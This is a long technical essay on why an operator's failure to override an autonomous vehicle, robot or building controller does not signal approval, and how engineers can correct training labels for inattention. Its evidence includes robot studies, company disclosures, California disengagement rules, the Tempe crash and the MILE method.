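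An operator may also override the robot because they prefer another way of doing the task. The robot's final policy often chose different actions than people had in the same situations, and Teegavarapu and colleagues think this was partly because there was more than one good solution, such as grasping an object from the left or the right. The robot also ended up further from finishing the task in 30% of the stretches that people controlled.

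#### An inference about narrow margins

If vehicle operators also intervene mainly when progress stalls, they may rarely override a controller that narrows its margin while making good progress. A reward for speed would then encourage closer passes and remove the controller's hesitation that prompts operators to intervene. This is an inference from robot arms to vehicles, and none of these studies tested it.

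*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* gives the inference some support. In this study of remote supervision, 27 people watched recordings of a robot exploring four simulated tunnels and could intervene once in each by setting a new waypoint. The robot eventually got stuck in three of the tunnels. In the fourth, it kept moving but chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a short unexplored one, and only a few participants recognised and corrected that mistake.

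The engineer can check whether a missing override means approval by sorting the passes in the vehicle's log by margin and progress. If operators override 12% of the passes where the vehicle hesitated at a wide margin, but only 2% of the fast passes at half a metre, their overrides mostly reflect impatience. The rarity of overrides at half a metre is then weak evidence that this margin is acceptable.

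#### Novices and experts

The 11 novices in the tunnel study intervened significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate and 5 experienced participants. Novices tended to react to obvious signs, such as the robot stopping near a wall, while more experienced participants gave it time to recover. One intermediate participant described waiting 10 to 20 seconds because the robot sometimes solved the problem by itself.

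An expert who doesn't intervene may therefore be waiting to see what happens, rather than approving or failing to pay attention. A company's override rate could also fall simply because its operators have gained experience. The evidence for the difference is weaker than the published significance levels suggest, because the analysis seems to treat 108 interventions by 27 people as independent.

The novices intervened earlier, but the study did not detect that the robot covered more ground after they stepped in than it would have alone. They still rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for the experienced group and 4.2 for the intermediates. Only 19 participants gave ratings, but the result is a reason not to rely on operators' own assessments of how well they supervise.

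#### Trust and the people who were on their phones

Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, used a similar shelf-picking robot without a second task. Their model treats trust as a hidden state that is either high or low, and estimates it from what people do. For items behind an obstacle, the probability that people left the robot alone was 0.94 when their trust was high and 0.43 when it was low. The 0.43 estimate is uncertain, with a standard error of 0.15. For items without an obstacle, the probability was at least 0.97 in both states.

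People with high trust also usually kept it after a failure on the harder items, with a probability of only 0.33 of dropping to low trust. The estimated trust level rose with the trust that participants reported in a survey, which suggests that the hidden state is related to trust as people understand it.

But the model has no separate state for someone who isn't watching. Mangalindan and colleagues recruited 39 people and discarded the data from six because of behaviour such as inattention, constantly checking a phone or failing to follow basic instructions, which they could see because they were in the room. In an ordinary log, a person who never looks up from a phone leaves a long run of steps without an override, and this model would count those as signs of high trust. A company that fits a trust model to its override data needs some other way to identify those people.

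### Five checks on real operators

Each of the following checks covers part of the question.

| Check | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze | Whether the operator looked at the gap in time to act | Whether she understood that she might have to act |
| Response to probes | Whether she was present and responsive at that moment | Whether she was judging the margin |
| Reaction time | How quickly she took over once a pass became unacceptable | How she would have reacted on passes she never overrode |
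| Hindsight questions | Whether she objects to a pass when she sees a recording | Whether she noticed it at the time |
| Override rate by hour and by operator | When overrides become rarer, and for whom | Whether attention, standards or traffic caused the change |

The engineer should decide what kind of gaze counts as watching before examining the data. One possible rule is that the operator looked at the gap for at least half a second during the three seconds before the closest point. A remote operator can satisfy that rule only if her screen shows the near side of the van. Counting any look at the screen would be too generous, since she may be reading a message on it.

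A probe is a small signal that the operator has to acknowledge, such as a light beside the video feed. It should appear at random times, because an operator can prepare for a signal that comes every ten minutes. If she answers 28 of 40 probes within two seconds, her response rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 55% to 82%. Probes may make her more alert than usual, which the engineer can check by comparing override rates on shifts with and without them. Unlike a planted test event, a probe doesn't require her to recognise a bad pass.

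To measure an operator's reaction time, we need to know when the pass became unacceptable to her. In the van record, the operator took the wheel at 2.5 seconds. If she later says that the 0.7-metre gap at 1.5 seconds was already too small, her reaction took one second. This measure leaves out her worst lapses, because a pass she never noticed has no reaction time. For example, an operator who misses eight bad passes and reacts to two others in 0.8 seconds has an excellent average of 0.8 seconds.

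The tunnel study asked participants after each run whether they had intervened early, late or on time, and why. For silent passes, the engineer can show the operator a recording and ask whether she would have taken over. The recording should stop before the outcome and should not reveal what she did, because she may otherwise defend her original decision. The engineer can check her answers by including some passes that she did override. If she now accepts many of these, either her standards have changed or the recording leaves out something she could see or feel in the vehicle.

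Complacency appeared after about 20 minutes in the flight simulator, so a daily average override rate could hide it. The engineer can group passes into ten-minute periods since the operator's last break and compare override rates for passes with similar margins and speeds. If the rate falls during each period of work and recovers after each break, while the policy stays the same, the operator is the more likely cause. Traffic can produce a similar pattern if breaks always fall at the same time of day, so it helps to vary the break times. Comparisons between operators need similar routes and should account for experience.

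### Telling a better controller from a less watchful operator

Suppose the engineers retrain the policy and overrides fall from 60 per 1,000 passes in March to 30 in June. The invented figures below show two ways this could happen, with watched passes counted from operators' gaze.

| Period | Passes watched | Overrides | Overrides per watched pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 600 | 60 | 10% |
| June, if the controller improved | 600 | 30 | 5% |
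| June, if operators watched less | 300 | 30 | 10% |

The override log is identical for the two versions of June, but the gaze data differs. The gaze data would not distinguish them if operators had kept looking at the vans but had stopped expecting to act, because they would then watch 600 passes and override 30, exactly as if the controller had improved. Gaze data can also make the controller look worse than it is if operators glance up only when the vehicle jolts, because the passes they watch are then worse than average.

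The engineer should therefore also compare passes that were equally close. The vehicle's sensors record the margin whether or not anyone is watching. If operators overrode 40% of passes between 0.8 and 0.9 metres in March and 20% of passes at the same distance and speed in June, a wider margin can't explain the drop. Smoother steering might explain part of it, since it could make the same gap look safer. The rest of the drop would mean that operators have become less watchful or more tolerant. Hindsight questions can help separate the two, because an operator who missed a bad pass should object when she sees it later, while one who has become more tolerant should not.

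A more direct test is to bring back the March policy for some passes, chosen at random, without telling the operators which policy is driving. This is reasonable only if the March policy is safe enough to use. Switching from pass to pass matters because whole days with the March policy might make operators more alert. If operators still override the March policy on 6% of passes, their behavior has probably not changed. If they override it on 3%, the same rate as for the new policy, the retraining has probably not reduced the need for overrides.

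The result may fall in between. If operators now override the old policy on 4% of passes and the new one on 3%, the change in operators accounts for the fall from 6% to 4%, and the new policy accounts for the rest. This assumes that traffic and routes are similar in both periods. Overrides are rare, so the test needs a lot of driving. Detecting a difference between 3% and 6% with 80% probability takes about 750 passes in each group, and detecting a smaller difference takes many more.

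Finally, the engineer compares the estimate of attention with the minimum from the simulated tests. Suppose that minimum was 30%, and the supervisor in those tests overrode 95% of the clearly bad passes she watched. She would have caught about 28% of all clearly bad passes. If real operators act on only 72% of the bad passes they watch, as on the test track, they have to watch about 40% of bad passes to catch as many. A record in which operators watched 35% of passes would then be unsuitable for retraining, even though it meets the original minimum.

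## Reading override data from vehicles, robots and buildings in use

The harm that inattentive operators do to a training record depends on how the company uses the record. Some companies may use takeovers only to find moments worth studying. Others may train the policy to copy the driving between takeovers, or score a step as acceptable because nobody overrode it. A company that claims to learn from interventions could mean any of these.

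Suppose the delivery vehicle passes 1,000 parked vans and operators override 20 of the passes. In one of the other 980, the vehicle passes 30 centimetres from a van while no operator is watching. If engineers use only the 20 overridden passes, the policy gets no correction for the close pass, but it also isn't taught that the pass was good. If they train the policy to imitate the other 980 or score them as acceptable, the close pass becomes a training example of acceptable driving.

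Learning by copying raises this problem only if the machine was driving, because a person who drives past the vans by hand has no controller to override.

### What the vehicle companies disclose

Waymo, which now runs driverless taxis, tested its cars in San Francisco in 2021 with specialists in the driver's seat, who could take over whenever they felt it appropriate. Waymo (2022) called the 2.7 million autonomous miles from that year critical for training and evaluating the system. That description is compatible with all three uses of the record.

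Waymo now has a different source of corrections, the logs of its driverless trips. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a program called the Critic, which searches these logs for poor driving. Waymo then generates better alternatives to what the vehicle did, trains on them and tests the result in simulation. Nobody sits in the driver's seat on these trips, so there is no operator whose failure to override could be misread as approval.

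But the Critic can also fail to flag bad driving. Waymo builds the Critic and the driving policy from the same underlying model, so they may share mistakes. If that model misjudges how far a van's mirror sticks out, the vehicle could pass too close and the Critic might not flag it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) acknowledges that without a discerning Critic, the driving system risks "grading its own homework". A separate program on the vehicle checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. It could catch the mirror error if it doesn't rely on the same misjudgement. Waymo does not explain whether the policy also copies driving that the Critic leaves unflagged.

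Tesla's FSD (Supervised) requires the driver to watch the road, so its record has the same ambiguity as the delivery vehicle's. Teslarati, a trade news site, reports that the model has trained on millions of video clips of human driving since version 12. The evidence that some of the clips are chosen because of takeovers is weaker. *Tesla FSD Production Deployment*, an unsigned compilation and not a Tesla document, lists takeovers among the events that trigger a data upload. It also lists moments when the software, running in the background while a human drives, predicts a different action from the driver's.

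Some selection seems unavoidable given the volume of data. EVBase, a vendor's blog, reports that Tesla's head of AI said in an October 2025 talk that the fleet produces 500 years of driving data per day. These accounts don't establish whether Tesla also copies the miles FSD drove under human supervision, or scores those miles as acceptable.

Engineers at Wayve, a British company, sort takeovers for debugging. According to a customer story from Foxglove, which supplies software for viewing robot data, they filter the log for operator interventions and rank them by impact and urgency. This shows that engineers use takeovers to decide what to examine, but not that takeovers become training data. Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* describes an early demonstration in which a system learned to drive in a day with occasional corrections from a safety driver. That is closer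 to learning from overrides, but it is poor evidence of what Wayve does now.

The clearest account comes from comma.ai, which sells a device that adds automated steering and speed control to ordinary cars. Its head of autonomy, Harald Schäfer, explained that its software, openpilot, learns by observing how people drive. In *Autonomy*, written before November 2024, Schäfer said the company hoped to learn from disengagements eventually. By then, openpilot was already driving more than half of the fleet's miles. A company in that position has to track whether a person or the software was driving, or its collection of human examples will gradually fill with the software's own driving.

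| Company | Do takeovers select events? | Does the policy copy uneventful driving? | Does silence count as approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | The Critic selects events from driverless trips | Unsettled for the machine's own driving | Unsettled for driving the Critic leaves unflagged |
| Tesla | Probably, but the evidence is second-hand | Human driving, yes; supervised FSD driving, unsettled | Unsettled |
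| Wayve | Yes, for debugging | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| comma.ai | A future plan in 2024 | Human driving, yes | Unsettled since 2024 |

These accounts therefore do not show that any of the four companies scores an operator's silence as approval. To find out, an auditor would need the training code or a precise description of the labels.

Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) provide a more definite case in *LaND*, which used disengagements as a direct learning signal for a research robot that drives on sidewalks. A human safety monitor disengaged the robot whenever it did something undesirable, and the robot learned from those events through reinforcement learning. VentureBeat quotes their claim that the method outperformed both imitation learning and other reinforcement learning methods on varied real sidewalks.

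As with other methods that learn from when people take over, the result depends on how closely the human supervisor watches. A researcher testing a new robot presumably watches closely, but a remote worker supervising several delivery robots at once may not.

### Disengagement reports

Under its 2018 rules, California required companies testing automated vehicles to report each year how many autonomous miles they had driven, and when and why the vehicles had disengaged. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a disengagement in a vehicle with a test driver was a deactivation of autonomous mode when the vehicle's technology failed or when safety required the driver to take control immediately.

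The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Final Statement of Reasons* for its new rules describes the old requirement more broadly, saying that companies had to report any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. If a test driver took over because the vehicle was driving too slowly behind a van, that would count under this description but probably not under the narrow one. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) called disengagements "a messy statistic" because different teams reported different things.

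#### Three reasons for a falling rate

Waymo's *Accelerating the pace of learning* (2017) presented a fall from 0.80 to 0.20 disengagements per 1,000 miles as progress. The vehicles may well have improved that much, but the rate could also have fallen without any improvement.

Suppose a fleet drives 60% of its miles in a city, with 1.2 disengagements per 1,000 miles, and 40% on highways, with 0.2. Its overall rate is 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.80 per 1,000 miles. If it drives only on highways the following year, the rate drops to 0.20 even though the software hasn't changed.

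Less watchful drivers could also lower the rate, as in the June example for the delivery vehicle. The causes can combine. If problems became half as common and drivers caught half the share they used to, the rate of driver-initiated disengagements would fall to a quarter of its earlier level. A company can check the first explanation by comparing the same roads in both years, but it needs evidence about the drivers to check the second.

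Disengagement rates from small samples are noisy. Electrek (2025) reported on crowd-sourced data for Tesla's FSD version 13. As volunteers nearly doubled the data from 8,000 miles, the average highway distance between disengagements fell from 723 to 624 miles. Even if the first 8,000 miles were all on highways, they included only about 11 highway disengagements, so chance alone could explain the drop.

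Tesla prefers to count miles between "necessary" disengagements. This excludes takeovers made for convenience, but someone has to decide afterwards which ones were necessary. It also leaves out every occasion when a takeover was necessary and nobody made it. In the crowd-sourced record, version 13 averaged 489 miles between necessary disengagements, compared with 183 for version 12.5. That is about a 2.7-fold improvement, whereas Tesla had claimed five- or sixfold. Outsiders cannot easily resolve the difference because, according to Fortune (2025), Elon Musk refuses to share the company's internal disengagement data.

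#### What California collects now

On 28 April 2026, California dropped disengagement reports because, the department said, they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies now report how often a test driver took over because of a *system failure*, meaning a malfunction that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving. They also report miles travelled, hard braking, and times when a driverless vehicle got stuck in a traffic lane and needed a person to move it.

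The new category is more precise, but it leaves out a kind of override that matters here. If a test driver grabs the wheel because the vehicle is passing 40 centimetres from a van, and every component is working as designed, there has probably been no system failure. The company would still log the takeover but would no longer report it to the state.

The braking reports have an advantage over both measures because they don't depend on whether anyone was watching. Braking by a vehicle in autonomous mode must be reported if it exceeds 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and reduces speed by at least 3 metres per second. The requirement covers vehicles under testing permits, on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or higher. A smooth, close pass on a residential street would therefore not appear in the reports.

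Disengagement reports were already covering a shrinking share of the driving. Companies logged more than 9 million test miles in California in the year to November 2025, nearly half of those miles without a test driver. The old rules did not require disengagement reports from companies with a permit for commercial deployment. Waymo, which had such a permit, drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025.

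The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines a test driver as someone expected to monitor the road and the vehicle and able to take over immediately. An auditor can't infer from this duty that the driver was fulfilling it during any particular step without an override.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was driving itself with one operator on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the operator's behaviour from an inward-facing camera and her phone records.

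She was streaming a television show. During the 31.5 minutes that the vehicle was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the stretch of road where the crash happened one lap later. In the final three minutes she looked down 23 times.

| Time before impact (s) | Event |
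|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 | The vehicle first detects the pedestrian, but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The vehicle leaves a curve, and the pedestrian is where an attentive driver would normally look |
| 1.2 | The vehicle recognises that a collision is imminent and holds back from braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer |

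The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

An override log would have given little warning. The vehicle itself initiated the only disengagement mentioned in the final 20 minutes. The operator took control three seconds after the alert, recorded the event on a tablet and switched the automation back on ten seconds later. This looks like the record of a responsive operator. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, had never received a reprimand and had earned a performance award a few months earlier.

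The timeline also shows a weakness in the gaze rule suggested earlier for the delivery vehicle, which counts an operator as watching if she looks for half a second during the last three seconds. The Tempe operator might have satisfied it by looking up one second before impact. The NTSB calculated that a driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve, which means no later than about two seconds before impact. A look after that was too late to prevent the crash by braking. The rule should count only looks that leave enough time to act at the vehicle's current speed.

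Uneventful driving is evidence about a hazard only if the vehicle encountered that hazard. Uber's vehicles had travelled the route about 50,000 times without revealing the danger. Their software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified the pedestrian, it also discarded her previous positions, so it could not predict her path.

The NTSB identified the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed several failings by Uber as contributing factors, including a lack of adequate mechanisms for dealing with automation complacency. Uber had reduced the crew from two to one, and it rarely reviewed the cabin video, although it could.

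The crash is a documented case of an inattentive operator whose silence did not mean approval. It does not show a learned controller narrowing its margins, because the failures the NTSB describes came from how engineers had designed the software's tracking and braking and did not require retraining on steps without an override.

#### Evidence that Uber's vehicles could collect

Uber's tablet let operators tag an unusual action by the vehicle without taking control. Such a tag is direct evidence that the operator did not approve of the action, even though they did not override it. If an operator tags a close pass and leaves the automation on, an engineer should remove the "acceptable" label from that pass. Operators also had ten seconds after a takeover to mark it as "Critical", for a potential hazard, or "Autonomy", usually for odd but harmless behaviour. Those labels would help an engineer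 separate dangerous passes from annoying ones.

Tagging takes an operator's eyes off the road and onto a tablet. After the crash, Uber added a second operator and began monitoring operators' attentiveness in real time. The NTSB recommended that the federal government check whether companies' test plans include adequate monitoring of any operators.

The kind of monitoring affects what an engineer can learn. On its web page *Article 39*, Tesla describes exemptions it wants from an international regulation on driver assistance. One would let the car withhold reminders to hold the wheel on highways when it can monitor the driver visually. Each reminder is a small test of the driver's readiness, much like the probes described earlier. Without the reminders, the company would still know where the driver was looking but would have fewer measurements of how quickly she responded.

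### Buildings

In buildings, too, a heating controller that learns from manual adjustments may receive none from people who are uncomfortable. The occupants of a cold office know they are cold even if they aren't watching the controller, but they may leave the thermostat alone because it is at the other end of the building or because a colleague would complain.

In a hypothetical office, everyone is comfortable at 21°C, and each degree below that causes one unit of discomfort. Walking to the thermostat takes two units of effort. The controller saves energy by lowering the temperature slightly each week until somebody objects. Nobody does until the room falls below 19°C, so the controller settles there and its log shows almost no overrides. If the occupants could object from their phones with half a unit of effort, it would settle at 20.5°C.

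This drift can occur even when people are always paying attention (an attention rate of 1, in the terms used earlier), because the effort of overriding shifts the intervention threshold. Making the override easier would help, but an eye tracker would not. If overrides rise sharply when people can object from their phones, many of the earlier hours without overrides did not indicate approval.

Resignation is harder to detect. If people raise the temperature several times and the controller lowers it again an hour later each time, they may give up and bring sweaters, and overrides fall to zero. The log then resembles that of a controller that has learned what people like. An engineer can look for repeated adjustments in the same direction, each soon reversed, followed by no further adjustments while the room is still cold. Hours when the room was empty need separate treatment because nobody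 was there to object.

The numbers in this example illustrate the mechanism but don't measure how common it is. To measure that, an engineer would have to ask the occupants of the actual building how often they had been uncomfortable and done nothing.

Vehicle operators face a similar cost if, for example, they have to write a report after every takeover.

### Questions for the company

An auditor could put these questions to a company that retrains a controller on override data:

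1. Who or what was in control at each step of the training data? If the machine was driving, does the policy learn to copy what it did?
2. What label does a silent step receive? The auditor should ask to see the labels for a wide pass that the operator watched, a close pass that nobody watched, and a step one second before a takeover.
3. What does the company count as an override? It should provide the raw number of disengagements as well as the number left after removing those it considers routine, unnecessary or started by the machine.
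4. How does it know that the operator was watching early enough to act? If it has cabin video, how many hours from ordinary shifts did someone review last month?
5. Can operators object to the machine's behaviour without taking over, and does an objection change the label?
6. What does an override cost the operator in time, paperwork, pay or standing with a manager? Did the override rate change when any of these changed?
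7. Did the fleet drive on the same kinds of road, at the same times and in similar traffic, before and after the override rate fell?
8. If software has replaced the human reviewer, which models and sensors does it share with the controller? What proportion of known bad passes does it flag?
9. How has the margin on silent steps changed with each version of the policy? The company should report the closest passes as well as the average.
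10. If every operator had stopped watching for the whole of last month, which of the company's safety figures would have got worse?

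## Correcting the labels with a model of the operator

Suppose the company's answers show that operators watched only about 30% of the delivery vehicle's passes. The engineer may still be able to use the record, but first needs a model of when an operator overrides the controller.

### How MILE models an override

*MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) treats an override as a decision that the operator makes before she sees the machine's next action. She compares what she would do with what she expects the machine to do, and overrides if her action seems better by enough to justify the effort of intervening. The paper's example is a robot moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a countertop. People are more likely to step in if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, because the outcome could be worse.

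If she would take action a in situation s, the probability that she overrides is

P(override) = Φ((Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c) / σ)

Q is the value of an action, where higher is better. E[Q(s, a′)] is the average value of the actions the operator expects from the machine, and c is the effort of intervening. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability, and σ determines how gradually that probability rises. This is a probit model.

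Suppose steering left near the van is worth 3, holding course is worth 0, the operator would steer left herself, and σ is 1. The table gives the probability that she overrides.

| What she expects the vehicle to do | Low effort (c = 1) | High effort (c = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Hold course | 98% | 50% |
| Either, with equal probability | 69% | 7% |
| Steer left | 16% | 0.1% |

The model therefore allows for operators who do not override even though they do not approve, either because they expect the vehicle to straighten up by itself or because they dislike the pass but think an override is not worth the trouble.

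#### Learning from both kinds of step

Q is unknown, so Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that the operator is a slightly noisy expert who chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q). The difference between two actions' values then equals the difference between their log-probabilities. In the van example, she steers left about 95% of the time, and ln(0.953/0.047) is about 3, which matches the difference in Q. The program can therefore replace Q with the log-probabilities of the policy it is training.

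It trains two neural networks together. One is the policy, which should end up acting as the operator would. The other is the *mental model*, which estimates what she expects the machine to do. For tasks with continuous actions, such as steering, the loss is

J = λJ₁ + (1 − λ)J₂

J₁ is large when the formula gave a low probability to the override or silence that occurred at a step. J₂ is large when the policy gave a low probability to the operator's actions during takeovers. J₁ updates both networks, while J₂ updates only the policy. Korkmaz and Bıyık set λ to 0.5 and discard the mental model after training.

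If the formula predicts an override and none comes, training on this loss can either raise the policy's estimate of the actions the operator seemed to expect or change the mental model so that she expected something better. It doesn't push the policy towards the machine's own action, as the methods that copy silent steps do.

### How well MILE worked

Korkmaz and Bıyık first tested MILE with simulated operators on a lunar lander and three robot-arm tasks. After one round of training on at most 15 episodes, MILE alone had the best result on two of the arm tasks. It tied for best with RLIF on the third, and with HG-DAgger and two methods that copy silent steps on the lander.

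A person then supervised a real robot arm that had to fit an octagonal block through a matching hole. The initial policy, trained on 120 human demonstrations, could not do it. After four rounds of three runs each, MILE succeeded 80% of the time, while the imitation methods used for comparison barely improved.

In a separate study, ten people supervised the same task, and MILE predicted their interventions better than either a neural network trained on earlier rounds or a baseline that always predicted no intervention. The participants intervened 30% to 40% of the time, so the baseline was right 60% to 70% of the time. For a vehicle whose operators override 5% of passes, the same prediction would be right 95% of the time and much harder to beat.

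The simulated results are weaker evidence than they look, because the simulated operators used MILE's own formula to decide when to override. They show that the program can learn from people who follow the formula. Only the two studies with real operators can test whether people do follow it, and those studies used a single task and people whose only job was to supervise.

#### Setting the effort by hand

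Korkmaz and Bıyık chose MILE's c and σ separately for each task instead of having the method learn them. The values ranged from 3 to 150 for c and from 1 to 200 for σ, partly because log-probabilities differ in scale between policies. In the simulations, they also tuned c to keep interventions below 30% of steps.

For the real arm, c was 70 and σ was 100, so an operator who expects no advantage from taking over still does so with probability Φ(−0.7), or 24%. That may fit people who intervene a third of the time, but it can't fit an operator who overrides 5% of passes. An engineer would have to raise c until the predictions matched the log, and c would then include the effect of any inattention in the log.

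#### Judging a single moment

Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that their formula uses only the current situation, so it can't represent someone who waits to see whether the robot recovers. They also assume that the operator has an accurate idea of what the policy will do. Teegavarapu and colleagues did not test MILE's formula, but their finding that people respond to stalled progress is another reason to doubt it.

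They also found that human corrections were poor guides to the best action. After the average correction, the robot needed about 3.2 times as many steps to finish as after the best available action. For full human demonstrations, the ratio was 1.9. J₂ trains the policy to reproduce corrections, so the policy would reproduce their faults too.

### Adding the attention rate

MILE has no term for whether the operator is watching. A summary from USC RASC, a robotics centre at the University of Southern California, states the assumption that if people chose not to intervene, the robot's actions were "already good enough". *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) argues more generally that someone who switches a robot off has also decided not to correct it, and that a learner can use that decision as evidence. But an operator who is reading a message when the vehicle reaches the van has made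 no decision about the pass.

Raising c cannot replace an attention term. Suppose an operator overrides 30% of passes where her own action is better by 3. With σ at 1, an engineer can match this rate by setting c to 3.5. The formula then predicts that she will override 99% of worse passes, where her action is better by 6. But if she overrides 30% because she watches only 30% of the time, she will override only 30% of the worse passes too.

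The simplest correction multiplies the two probabilities:

P(override) = *a* × P(override if watching)

Here *a* is the attention rate. Korkmaz and Bıyık did not test this version, but an engineer could put it into J₁ without changing the rest of the method. For a silent step where a watching operator would have overridden with 98% probability, the original loss is 3.8, so training pushes the model strongly toward rating the pass as acceptable. With *a* at 0.3, the loss is 0.35, and its gradient with respect to the predicted probability is about a hundred times smaller.

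#### Fifty overrides in a thousand passes

An engineer can use the same correction without a neural network. If operators override 50 of 1,000 passes and their attention rate is 0.3, a watching operator would override 0.05/0.3 = 16.7% of passes. The standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95/1,000)/0.3, or about 2.3 percentage points.

An operator who watched every pass would have overridden about 167 of them, but the record contains only 50 overrides. The other 117 or so are among the 950 silent passes, so a rule that labels silence as approval mislabels about one silent pass in eight.

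The standard error of 2.3 points leaves out uncertainty in the attention rate. If attention is really 0.2, the answer is 25%, and if it is 0.4, the answer is 12.5%. If the estimate of 0.3 came from checking whether the operator was watching in 100 randomly chosen passes, including that uncertainty raises the standard error to about 3.4 points. Ten times as much driving would lower it only to about 2.6, because most of the remaining error comes from the attention estimate.

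The calculation also assumes that operators are as likely to watch a bad pass as a good one. If they watch 30% of passes overall but 80% of the bad ones, because a narrowing gap makes them look up, only about 6% of passes are bad. If they watch just 10% of the bad ones, half of all passes are bad. The engineer therefore needs the attention rate for bad passes as well as the average.

### Why the record can't separate inattention from approval

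The next table divides the same 1,000 passes by margin. The last four columns give the share of passes that a watching operator would override, for four possible attention rates.

| Margin | Passes | Overrides | Attention 1 | Attention 0.4 | Attention 0.3 | Attention 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 100 | 12 | 12% | 30% | 40% | 60% |
| 0.8 m | 300 | 24 | 8% | 20% | 27% | 40% |
| 1.2 m | 600 | 14 | 2% | 6% | 8% | 12% |
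| All | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 12.5% | 16.7% | 25% |

A tolerant operator who always watches and a strict one who watches a fifth of the time would produce the same log. The log determines only the product of attention and strictness, so all four columns fit it equally well. More driving would make the override counts more precise but would not show which column is right. If an engineer let the program learn attention too, its estimate would depend on its starting values or on the assumed shape of the override curve.

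The record does show that operators watched at least 12% of the half-metre passes, because they overrode that share and can only override passes they are watching. If attention is the same at every margin, the ranking of margins also holds, because half-metre passes are the worst in every column. An engineer can therefore learn which passes operators like least, but not whether operators would accept those passes.

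The shape of the curve can help estimate how often the operator is watching. As passes get closer, a watching operator should eventually override nearly all of them, so the recorded override rate should level off at the attention rate. If it levels off at 30%, a reasonable guess is that the operator is watching 30% of the time. But the engineer needs many very close passes to find that level, and such passes may themselves attract attention. The curve would also level off at 30% if three operators in ten objected to close passes and the other seven never did. Comparing operators individually would help rule that out.

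#### When a learner can infer a person's habits

Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, did manage to infer what silence meant from the training record. People taught a cartoon dog to chase rats, using rewards and punishments. The model has three parameters: the chance ε that the trainer misjudges an action, the chance μ⁺ that she is silent after an action she thinks right, and the chance μ⁻ that she is silent after one she thinks wrong. Then

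P(silent | right) = (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻

P(silent | wrong) = εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻

If an operator never praises, watches 30% of the time, and objects whenever she sees something she thinks is wrong, μ⁺ is 1 and μ⁻ is 0.7. With ε at 0.05, a silent step has about the same weight as in the earlier calculation for the same attention rate.

In their first study, a learner with fixed values for these parameters learned the whole task in 53% of sessions. A learner that ignored silence did so in 17%, and one that counted silence as a reward of zero did so in 19%. The second study involved more dog trainers, who tended to reward right actions and stay silent after wrong ones. In that study, a learner that inferred each trainer's habits succeeded in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for the learner with fixed values.

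The program could infer the trainers' habits because they rated some actions explicitly. Once it knows the right action for one situation, it can count how often the trainer is silent after right and wrong actions there. An override log contains no praise, so it never confirms that an action was right. Loftin, Peng and colleagues also found that trainers mostly punished, the style closest to overriding, in only 6 of 227 training sessions.

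A learner can lose the entire benefit of modelling its teacher if the model is wrong. When *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (2021) replaced human teachers with a random one, the learner that modelled its teacher lost its advantage over a simpler learner, and its results varied much more.

#### Comparing silence with explicit answers

*Bsmooth* (2016), a study of data retrieval, deals with a similar ambiguity. A worker who accepts the default meaning of a search term may agree with it or may be too lazy to change it. The study compared how often workers accepted a default with how often they picked the same option when they had to choose explicitly. The two rates were similar, so laziness had little effect there.

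The equivalent for the vehicle would be to ask operators for explicit verdicts on a random sample of passes. If they object to 16.7% of the sample but override only 5% of passes in traffic, they override about 30% of the passes they object to. This rate reflects both attention and willingness to act, and the engineer often needs that combined figure.

### Treating unwatched passes as missing data

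Statisticians often work with data that has missing outcomes. An unwatched pass is one such case, because the vehicle's sensors record the pass but nobody records whether the operator would have accepted it. Three established methods could apply.

#### Weighting by the chance of being watched

The first method uses only the passes that the operator watched and weights each by one divided by its chance of being watched. Suppose the vehicle makes 500 passes near junctions and 500 on straight roads, and the operator watches 60% of the first group and 10% of the second. She overrides 30 of the 300 passes she watches near junctions and 10 of the 50 she watches on straight roads.

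Without weights, the operator overrides 40 of 350 watched passes, or 11.4%. With weights, the 30 overrides near junctions count as 50 and the 10 on straight roads count as 100, giving 150 overrides in 1,000 passes, or 15%. The unweighted figure is too low because she rarely watches the roads where she objects most often.

This works only if, within each group, the passes she watches are like the ones she doesn't. If she looks up on straight roads only when the vehicle jolts, the weights multiply the error. The method also makes results noisier, since each override on a straight road counts ten times. It provides no information about a kind of road she never watches.

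#### Modelling attention and objection together

A *selection model* has one equation for whether the operator watches and another for whether she objects. It allows an unrecorded factor to affect both, such as a jolt that draws her eye and annoys her. To separate the equations convincingly, the engineer needs a variable that affects whether she watches but not what she objects to. Without one, the estimates depend heavily on an assumed probability distribution.

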